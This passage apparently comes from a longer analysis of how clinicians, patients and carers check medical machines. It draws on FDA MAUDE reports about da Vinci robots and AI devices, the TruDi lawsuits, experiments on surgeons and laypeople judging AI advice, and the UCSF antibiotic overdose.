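Incident reports come from ordinary practice, where machines usually fail less often than in the experiments and clinicians may have used them for years. The reports might therefore show how people check a machine they have come to rely on, which an experiment with a few dozen cases cannot. The main US collection is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports on suspected medical device problems. It documents thousands of failures but contains little about how closely people were monitoring the devices.

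### How a report reaches MAUDE

US rules require manufacturers and importers to report an event when they suspect that a device contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that could have done so. They have 30 days from learning of the event. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days, but do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors, patients and caregivers can also report events.

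If the tip of a robot's instrument breaks off inside a patient, the hospital may tell the manufacturer. Someone at the company, who probably never saw the operation, then describes what happened, adds the results of any investigation and classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury, a death or something else. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) examined in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, so most of the record comes from companies with an interest in how the events are described.

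People can file a report when they only suspect that a device caused harm, so a report does not prove that it did. According to Reuters, the FDA cautions that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

The reports don't give a failure rate either. The count includes duplicates and misses unreported events. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people used a device without trouble, so a hundred reports could come from a thousand operations or a million.

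### What goes wrong with da Vinci robots

The largest analyses concern the da Vinci robot. The surgeon sits at a console with a magnified three-dimensional view, and the robot translates the surgeon's hand, wrist and finger movements into precise movements of small instruments inside the patient. It does not decide where to cut. A surgeon interviewed in Relias Media's *Ethical Problems When Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance During Surgery* finds that patients often wrongly assume the robot operates on its own while the surgeon watches.

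Surgeons use the robot more than a million times a year, and reports of its mechanical failures can show whether it ever fails. Because the robot doesn't give surgeons advice, these reports cannot show how surgeons respond to bad advice.

Alemzadeh and colleagues wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013, and reviewed its output by hand. They found 10,624 reports on robotic surgery. Of these, 8,061 were labeled as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths, and the other 1,028 had another label or none. Leveson, one of the researchers, had earlier reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents.

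In 1,557 of the reports, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Another 1,111 described sparks, or burns and holes in an instrument's protective cover. In 1,078 reports, which included 52 injuries and two deaths, instruments moved without a command, switched themselves on or off, or otherwise failed to work as intended. Only 787 reports involved system errors or lost or blurred video, but these problems accounted for 59% of the cases in which the surgeon stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way.

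Surgeons can notice most of these failures without being suspicious of the robot, because the picture goes dark or the robot stops with an error code. Surgical teams also found 1,019 malfunctions before the operation began. Believing that the machine is flawless can do little harm when the failure is this obvious. That belief was more dangerous with the Therac-25, because it could display an underdose while delivering an overdose.

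Alemzadeh and colleagues also read a sample of reports from 2000 to 2012 to see what the reporters blamed. Of 410 injury reports, 254 (62%) involved a device malfunction and 29 (7.1%) a mistake by the surgeon or staff. In 77, the cause was not available. Of 86 reported deaths, reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery and six to mistakes.

Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that human errors are less likely to reach MAUDE, which is meant for reports of device problems. The sample therefore does not show that malfunctions injure almost nine patients for every one injured by a mistake. Suppose malfunctions and mistakes each injured 1,000 patients, but hospitals and manufacturers reported half of the malfunctions and only 6% of the mistakes. MAUDE would then contain 500 reports of malfunctions and 60 of mistakes, close to the ratio in the sample.

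A single label can also leave out some of an incident's causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that prevented it from continuing. The team had too little training for this problem, and the surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation took very long, the carbon dioxide that keeps the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. The report could be classified as a malfunction or as a mistake, though it describes both.

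### Why the counts do not give a rate

Some hospitals have published their own records of robot failures, and these give a rough measure of how many malfunctions MAUDE misses. The malfunctions in MAUDE amounted to 0.46% of US robotic operations, while the hospitals reported an average of about 3%. If the hospitals' figure held nationwide, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions in the period's 1.745 million operations, and MAUDE would contain fewer than one in six of them.

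The shortfall may be smaller, since the hospitals' figures ranged from 0.4% to 8%. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and found malfunctions in 1.0% of procedures and injuries from malfunctions in 0.01%. At that rate, MAUDE captured nearly half of the malfunctions. But 25 hospitals are very unlikely to have performed 3.3 million procedures, so some of the studies probably relied on large databases that have gaps of their own.

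Reporting habits also change. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold from 2006 to 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Reports of broken instruments jumped suddenly after mid-2012. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest this was because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices that year, mostly for broken cables, and because the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. Injuries and deaths per operation, counted by the date of the operation, had stayed roughly constant since 2007.

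The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013 alone. Many of those 938 must have concerned operations in earlier years, because the injury rate by date of operation shows no such surge. Anyone who looked only at the number of reports received each year would have thought the robot had suddenly become much more dangerous.

A newer analysis covers the period from January 2015 to June 2025. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports over an estimated 15.9 million operations. Dividing the earlier counts by the number of operations gives a comparison:

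| | 2000–2013 | January 2015–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
| Operations | 1.745 million | 15.9 million (estimate) |
| Reports per 100,000 operations | about 609 | 420.1 |
| Injuries per 100,000 operations | about 80 | 55.2 |
| Deaths per 100,000 operations | about 8 | 3.1 |

The two periods are hard to compare, so the fall of more than half in reported deaths per operation may not mean that robotic surgery became safer. The earlier total counts only US operations, while the later one appears to include operations in other countries, whose incidents may be less likely to reach a US database. If half of the 15.9 million operations took place abroad and none of their incidents reached MAUDE, the later US rate would be about 840 reports per 100,000 operations, higher than before. The manufacturer also changed its reporting practices in 2012, after most of the earlier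 period had passed.

Comparing models within the same period avoids some of these problems. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times as many reported injuries per operation as the X and Xi models, and about six times as many reported deaths. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and hospitals may be more likely to report incidents with a less familiar machine, so the SP is not necessarily 30 times as dangerous.

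### Reports on AI devices

Devices that use machine learning are more relevant to supervision, because many produce results that someone has to interpret. MAUDE received at least 266 reports on 25 such devices between January 2015 and October 2021. In 203 reports, the device failed to capture any data, often because of a mechanical fault such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 reports involved algorithm errors, such as an inaccurate measurement of bladder volume or too high an insulin dose. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

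Eighteen reports (7%) were about problems with how people used the device. Ten of these involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Reports of use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

That ratio describes the reports and may not hold for the devices in general. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could have hurt someone, even if nobody was hurt. They may never hear about harmless misuse, so the misuse cases in MAUDE will tend to be ones in which someone was hurt.

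Five of the 18 use problems involved people who checked their hearts with a home electrocardiogram device during a heart attack. The device reported a normal rhythm. One person, who had a completely blocked artery, put off seeking emergency care because of this result and later wrote that the device "said nothing was wrong". Another got a similar result but called an ambulance anyway.

These are among the few reports that record what a user believed. The users overestimated what the device could do, which is different from believing that it never errs. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and a person's rhythm can remain normal during a heart attack, so the reading may have been correct each time. Knowing the device's error rate for irregular rhythms would not have helped these users. The manufacturer pointed to the labelling and attributed the events to user error.

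In another case, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. A later review of the plan missed the change, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The report gives no reason for the failed review. The reviewer may have trusted the software, had other plans waiting, or been unable to see the shift on the screen.

Only 11 of the 266 reports describe a user who caught a potentially harmful problem in time, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation. People have less reason to report a mistake they corrected, so the reports can't show what share of errors people catch.

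Incident reports often leave it unclear whether AI was involved. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. If all the unclear cases were also counted as potentially related, the share would be about 60%.

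Reuters searched a larger set and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Even a specific allegation can be hard to settle. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed and on "user confusion".

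Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because a company recalls a product after accepting that something about it needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that entered the market by the same route.

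That route, known as 510(k), does not require a manufacturer to test a device on patients beforehand. After adjustment for other factors, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Clinicians who take FDA clearance as proof that software works on patients like theirs may therefore expect too much of the software, even if they don't think it infallible. Still, about 94% of the devices had no recall, though they may have made errors, because software can work as its maker intended and still miss some cancers.

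### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi sinus navigation system had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson unit that sold it, added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In its February 2026 investigation, Reuters counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since the change.

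According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in parts of it. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Reuters could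 not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), a roughly ninefold increase. Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi in each period, so the increase may only reflect wider use. The number of reports per operation would be unchanged if use also grew ninefold, but would have more than quadrupled if use only doubled. Lawsuits may also have led people to report problems they would not have reported before, as publicity may have done for the da Vinci robot in 2013.

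A real increase in position errors would not necessarily be caused by the AI either. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Tracking the instrument is a separate function, and it can fail even when no AI is involved. One of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices describes spinal surgery in which soft tissue may have deflected a needle, so that the display showed a different path from the real one.

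The same surgeon performed both operations, and the lawsuits also suggest different things about what he believed. A lawyer for one patient told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which would fit a surgeon who trusted a wrong display. But the other patient's suit alleges that he had warned Acclarent about unresolved issues before it added the AI. If so, he knew the system was imperfect when he used it. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning.

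### What the surgeon believed

The reports and recalls show that surgical robots and AI devices sometimes fail, but they can't show how many clinicians believe otherwise. A MAUDE report covers the device, the event and the manufacturer's comments. It does not routinely record how reliable the surgeon thought the device was, or whether the surgeon checked the display against anything else.

An injury that follows a wrong display can have very different explanations. The surgeon may have thought the system infallible and never tested it against a bony landmark. Or the surgeon may have tested it at one point, found it accurate, and gone on to operate farther away, where it was not. Or the surgeon may have doubted the display but had to act quickly because of bleeding. Such a case fits both the belief view and the workload view, and an investigator would need to know what the surgeon looked at,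 and when, to choose between them.

### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

An experiment can at least show how surgeons respond to wrong guidance. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in a newsletter for surgeons, summarises one by Morais and colleagues in the journal *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons looked at still images from 20 moments in robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that imitated an AI system's output and suggested where to cut. Some of the overlays were wrong.

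The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, and made the right decision 65.4% of the time overall. These percentages imply that there were about 160 decisions on correct overlays:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlay correct** | about 123 | about 37 |
| **Overlay wrong** | 43 | 28 |

The surgeons could tell good overlays from bad ones to some extent, but they accepted good ones only about 16 percentage points more often. If they had accepted every overlay, they would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than they were. This supports deferring to the machine only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The surgeons' rejections stopped 28 wrong cuts but also discarded 37 good suggestions, which is worthwhile if a wrong cut does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good suggestion. In gallbladder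 surgery it probably does far more harm, since a surgeon who rejects a good line can still choose another safe one, while a cut in the wrong place may injure a bile duct.

Like most of the experiments with other clinicians, this one does not show why participants accepted wrong suggestions. A still image also leaves out much of what a surgeon normally uses to judge, including how the tissue moves when an instrument pulls on it. STITCHES notes that the experiment cannot show how real systems will perform during operations, but concludes that human review is not a reliable safeguard.

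*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, also warns that surgeons may defer to an AI tool without enough scrutiny. It attributes this risk to how people interpret the output, even when the code and data are sound.

Good guidance can also make surgeons safer. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose where to cut during stomach operations, with and without AI that identified the anatomy. Three experts rated the chosen cutting lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the AI as without it. If 40% of lines had been unsafe without the AI, for instance, about 14% would have been unsafe with it.

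The two experiments differed in the AI's role as well as its quality. Morais and colleagues' overlays proposed a cut that the surgeon could simply accept. In the stomach experiment, the AI supplied information about the anatomy, and the surgeon still had to choose where to cut. Having to choose may keep surgeons thinking about the decision, although neither experiment compared the two designs directly.

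Experienced surgeons may gain less from such help. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* describes a randomised study in which surgeons watched videos of real operations and recorded any injury they saw. On one video, surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic skills recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with AI overlays and 84.6% without them, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers speculate that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they usually search an image. This could happen even to surgeons who don't believe in the AI at all.

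Incident reports are unlikely to settle these questions soon. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) found that surgeons considered AI guidance during operations useful but that few had adopted it in routine practice, so there are few real operations in which it could have misled anyone.

### When the robot does the operating

A surgeon who controls every movement of a robot is not supervising it in the way a radiologist supervises a screening program. That changes once the robot starts to choose its own movements. Jacobs (2026), a surgeon writing in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, describes six levels of autonomy:

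| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon does everything |
| 1 | The robot assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The surgeon hands specific tasks to the robot |
| 3 | The surgeon selects a strategy and the robot carries it out |
| 4 | The robot makes decisions under the surgeon's supervision |
| 5 | The robot operates without supervision |

Jacobs writes that surgery has reached level 4 and mentions robots that have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. The best-known demonstration used tissue outside a living body. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that a Johns Hopkins system called SRT-H removed eight gallbladders from such tissue in 2025. Most robots in the 2024 survey of FDA-cleared systems were at level 1.

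SRT-H learned from videos of surgeons. It worked through 17 steps on each gallbladder, such as finding the ducts and arteries, clipping them and making the cuts, and it coped when the researchers changed its starting position or the appearance of the tissue. It succeeded in all eight operations, but eight are too few to show much about how often it would fail. A robot that fails in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. SRT-H was also not tested on living patients, who bleed, breathe and can develop complications.

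Nordqvist expects surgeons to do more planning and supervising as robots take over individual steps. Surgeons would decide when a patient's anatomy was too unusual for the robot, and take over if there were complications. They could then make two kinds of error that are impossible when they make every movement themselves. They could approve a bad plan, or fail to stop a bad movement because the robot gave no warning. With other AI systems, these are called commission and omission errors.

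This job does not simply get easier as the robot becomes more reliable. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would go wrong in about 16% of operations, and the surgeon would have to intervene often enough to stay alert. At 99.9% per step, something would go wrong in only about one operation in 59. A surgeon who did 200 operations a year would have to intervene in three or four of them, after long stretches in which watching seemed pointless.

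Bainbridge doubted that anyone could keep watching reliably under these conditions. The surgeon would also be out of practice. As Nordqvist points out, surgeons build confidence through repeated hands-on work, and the routine steps they learn on may be the first that robots take over. A trainee who has mostly watched a robot place clips will have to place one by hand for the first time when the robot has failed and the artery is bleeding.

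Patients may not realise how much still depends on the surgeon. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants commonly saw these robots as more "objective" than surgeons and less likely to cause harm through error. A patient who expects this has little reason to ask whether the surgeon could take over in an emergency.

Responsibility for a failure is also unsettled. Jacobs asks whether it would fall on the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer. A surgeon who had two seconds to stop a wrong cut might still get the blame, as the person nearest to the accident.

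Robots with more autonomy could at least provide better evidence about how surgeons supervise them. Jacobs notes that AI systems already track the robot's every movement. If they also recorded when the robot went off course and when the surgeon intervened, investigators could measure how long the surgeon took to react, which they can seldom do from MAUDE reports. They still couldn't tell whether misplaced confidence caused a delay unless they had asked surgeons, before anything went wrong, how often they expected the robot to fail.

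## How patients and caregivers check AI

A patient who doubts a chatbot's answer may have nothing to compare it with except a website or another chatbot, whereas a surgeon who doubts a suggested cut can look at the tissue. Asking a clinician is the check most likely to work, but many people use a chatbot to find out whether they need to see a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots advise patients to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

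Patients can also act on an answer that nobody else has seen. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3.

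The man had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as an experiment on himself, so he may have trusted his own plan at least as much as the machine. In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found that they now left things out, and a patient is less likely to notice an omission than a strange recommendation.

### Rating the answers

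Laypeople find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers high in accuracy and 44% low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers written by doctors.

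In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, which is no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, people judged the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate answers.

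These people did not know that the advice came from a machine, so belief in infallible machines cannot explain why they accepted it. When the researchers named a source in the third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them. The paper's results fit better with people judging an answer by how it reads, and trusting doctors more, than with the excessive trust in AI that its title suggests.

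Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. Each physician scored an answer 3 for accurate, 2 for maybe or 1 for inaccurate, and a total of 9 or less counted as low accuracy. An answer that three physicians scored as maybe and one as accurate would therefore count as low accuracy. Participants gave ratings and intentions, but nobody observed what they would do when ill.

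The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT the kind of incomplete questions that people ask when diagnosing themselves. Experts and non-experts evaluated 94 answers, and the two groups agreed only 34% of the time.

### Choosing what care to seek

A person's judgment of an answer doesn't always predict whether they will do the right thing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what people decided to do. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked them to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they thought might be responsible.

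The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group and tested the three models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
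| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | A little under half | No significant difference from people using a model |

Much of the loss occurred before the model could give a useful answer. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario.

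The rest of the loss, at least 34 points, came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Participants would have named a relevant condition about twice as often if they had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned. This looks more like under-reliance than blind faith in the machine, although people may have forgotten or misunderstood a suggestion rather than rejected it.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant, so copying them all would have been a poor way to understand an illness. The users' final lists were shorter, but still only 38.7% of the conditions on them were relevant. Users discarded relevant suggestions almost as readily as irrelevant ones.

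The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two users who described symptoms of the same condition, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. It told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller. It correctly told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room. Neither could see the other's conversation, so the user told to rest had no sign that a slightly different description would have changed the answer.

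Bean and colleagues found a few people who managed the chatbot well. One seems to have held back a symptom to test the conditions it suggested, and others steered the conversation away from mistakes. But two people justified their choices as if the model were human, saying for instance that it "seemed pretty confident". These examples are too few to show how often people check.

Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the medical side of the trial, warned in a University of Oxford statement that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial shows that chatbots can give dangerous advice, but it does not show that people who used one chose care less well than people who did not. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Participants were paid a small amount to read about someone else's symptoms, and a frightened person in pain might check a chatbot's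 advice more or less carefully than they did.

Researchers collected the responses between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. But a better model may not help if the user leaves out the symptom that matters. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Tests with simulated patients also predicted those results poorly. When another language model played the patient, it chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the results with real people.

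*CARE-Bench* cites a more recent test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The test used written cases without human users, so it doesn't measure how many of these mistakes users would have caught.

Overruling such software would not necessarily make people safer. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports that a symptom checker was right in 91% of test cases based on real patients whom health services had assessed wrongly. It also cites four studies in which laypeople assessed cases themselves and were right only 47% to 62% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who often overruled the checker would probably add more errors than they removed.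 The same person would benefit from overruling a chatbot that missed half of all emergencies, but would need to know which kind of system they were using.

Asking chatbots better questions might help patients. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) asks whether Britain's National Health Service should teach patients to use commercial chatbots safely, although it has no obvious mandate to. Unlike a warning that AI makes mistakes, lessons in what to tell a chatbot would address the problem of users leaving out symptoms, as they did in the Oxford trial.

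### Warnings about the AI's limits

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning would work better. The researchers randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards described the risks in general terms or in relation to health, with or without explaining how the models produce those risks. Everyone then viewed the same five prepared conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

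The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people who saw only the disclaimer trusted the chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. The cards also lowered trust more among people who knew less about AI, who otherwise trusted it more.

However, the cards did not make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who prefer not to think analytically. People still preferred chatbots to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

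Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, preferences and confidence but did not ask anyone to catch an error, so the lower trust may lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad. Greater confidence might not have been better either, because people in Shekar and colleagues' first experiment were just as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to testing whether people can judge individual answers. They showed 418 UK adults 15 skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of the chance of melanoma, a score for how reliable the estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. The other groups received less information, and one of them saw no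 examples.

People who had learned about this weakness rated the individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples. The two groups' general trust in the system did not differ after the researchers adjusted for how readily people trusted AI beforehand. No one's trust became better matched to the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants were not told the correct diagnoses and so never found out when the AI was wrong. Patients who use a skin app at home are in much the same position unless they later see a doctor.

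Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained an average of 30.6% of the variation in how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added 3.2%. But some of that gap comes from how they measured the match. If everyone gives the AI 70 out of 100, their ratings will be 10 points off for a set in which it scores 80 and 20 points off for one in which it scores 90, even though the set had no effect on their ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

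### When a clinician uses the AI

Patients often encounter medical AI through a clinician, and have to judge both. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and showed each a video of a technician doing the scan. Depending on the video, at two points the technician consulted a reference book, asked an AI to check the scan, or had an AI monitor it automatically. In half of the videos, the technician made and corrected a mistake at each point. The scan always succeeded, and the AI was never wrong.

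Viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average with automatic monitoring, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician consulted the book. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. A technician who opens a book during a scan may look unprepared, so the result does not show that patients prefer a monitored technician to one who works unaided.

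Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the technician, even though the final scan was good, but did not significantly affect trust in the AI that caught them. The same team found a similar pattern in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, an experiment in which 157 people received help choosing university courses. People trusted advisers less when the advisers made mistakes, but did not trust the AI more for correcting them. In this experiment, however, how the adviser used AI did not significantly affect people's ratings of the adviser.

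Because the AI in the ultrasound videos made no errors, viewers had good reason to find its presence reassuring. A real patient may be just as reassured when the AI is wrong, and so ask fewer questions. Kim and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the technician again, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens.

Some patients may also be mistaken about who is operating on them. Behrends reports in *AI in surgery* that Jörg-Peter Ritz, president of a German surgical society, told a 2026 congress that many patients think a surgical robot operates by itself. This agrees with the American surgeon's impression described earlier, but both are clinicians' impressions, without survey figures to show how common the belief is. A patient who believes this may ask how reliable the robot is but not how many such operations the surgeon has done, which the patient could find out and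 act on.

### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

Nurses know more than patients and can be the last people able to stop a mistake. In July 2013 a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. He had a seizure but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the error in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). It involved a conventional prescribing system and a dispensing robot, not AI.

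The boy normally took one tablet, which contained 160 milligrams of the drug used to calculate the dose. He weighed 38.6 kilograms, and hospital policy required doctors to prescribe by weight for children under 40 kilograms. His doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which came to 193 milligrams and did not match a whole tablet. A pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the system was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so it multiplied 160 by 38.6 and got 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.

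The system warned both the doctor and the pharmacist of an overdose, and both dismissed the alerts. They were used to clicking past many alerts, most of them unimportant, and the warning about a dose nearly 39 times too high looked much like the others. The robot then packed the tablets as ordered, whereas a person counting them by hand might have asked why one boy needed so many.

The nurse noticed that the number was strange, but she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order and that the hospital treated rare diseases in unusual ways. When she scanned the barcodes, the computer confirmed that she had the right drug and dose for the patient, which reassured her.

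The scan could only show that the tablets matched the order. It would have given the same result whether the order was right or wrong, so it should not have changed her opinion of the order. If she had thought there was a one in ten chance of a mistake in the order before scanning, she should have thought the same afterwards. The same was true of the robot, so neither machine could catch the doctor's error, though both seemed to be independent checks.

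The nurse therefore does not seem to have believed that machines never err. She had doubts, but mistakenly thought the scan could settle them. Her confidence also came from the two people who had approved the order.

Her working conditions made it harder to pursue the doubt. According to Wachter, she was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, the nurse in charge was busy, and she did not want to look foolish by asking. She would have faced the same awkward conversation even if she had understood barcodes better. A prescribing system that refused to accept such a dose would have protected the boy whatever she believed, as the hardware on the Therac-20 protected its patients.

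### Family and home carers

Relatives often supervise machines for much longer than nurses do, and without colleagues to ask. The parent of a child with diabetes may rely on an automated insulin system, which reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Unlike most chatbot users, the parent has a good independent check, a finger-prick test that can show whether the sensor is wrong. But each test is unpleasant for the child, and at night it may wake them both.

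Much of the research on how families live with these systems consists of interviews and questionnaires. Parents can report sleeping better or worrying less, but their answers do not measure how often they test the sensor, or whether they test it less after months without a problem. Better sleep could mean that a parent has become complacent or that the system has made some of the old checks unnecessary. To tell which, researchers would need to record how often parents do finger-prick tests and compare that with how often the sensor is wrong.

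Remote monitoring and fall detection are harder to check, because a carer who is somewhere else sees the alarms but not the falls that the device misses. A record of relatives' calls and visits before and after they installed the device would show whether it changed how often they check on the person, which their accounts of feeling reassured do not.

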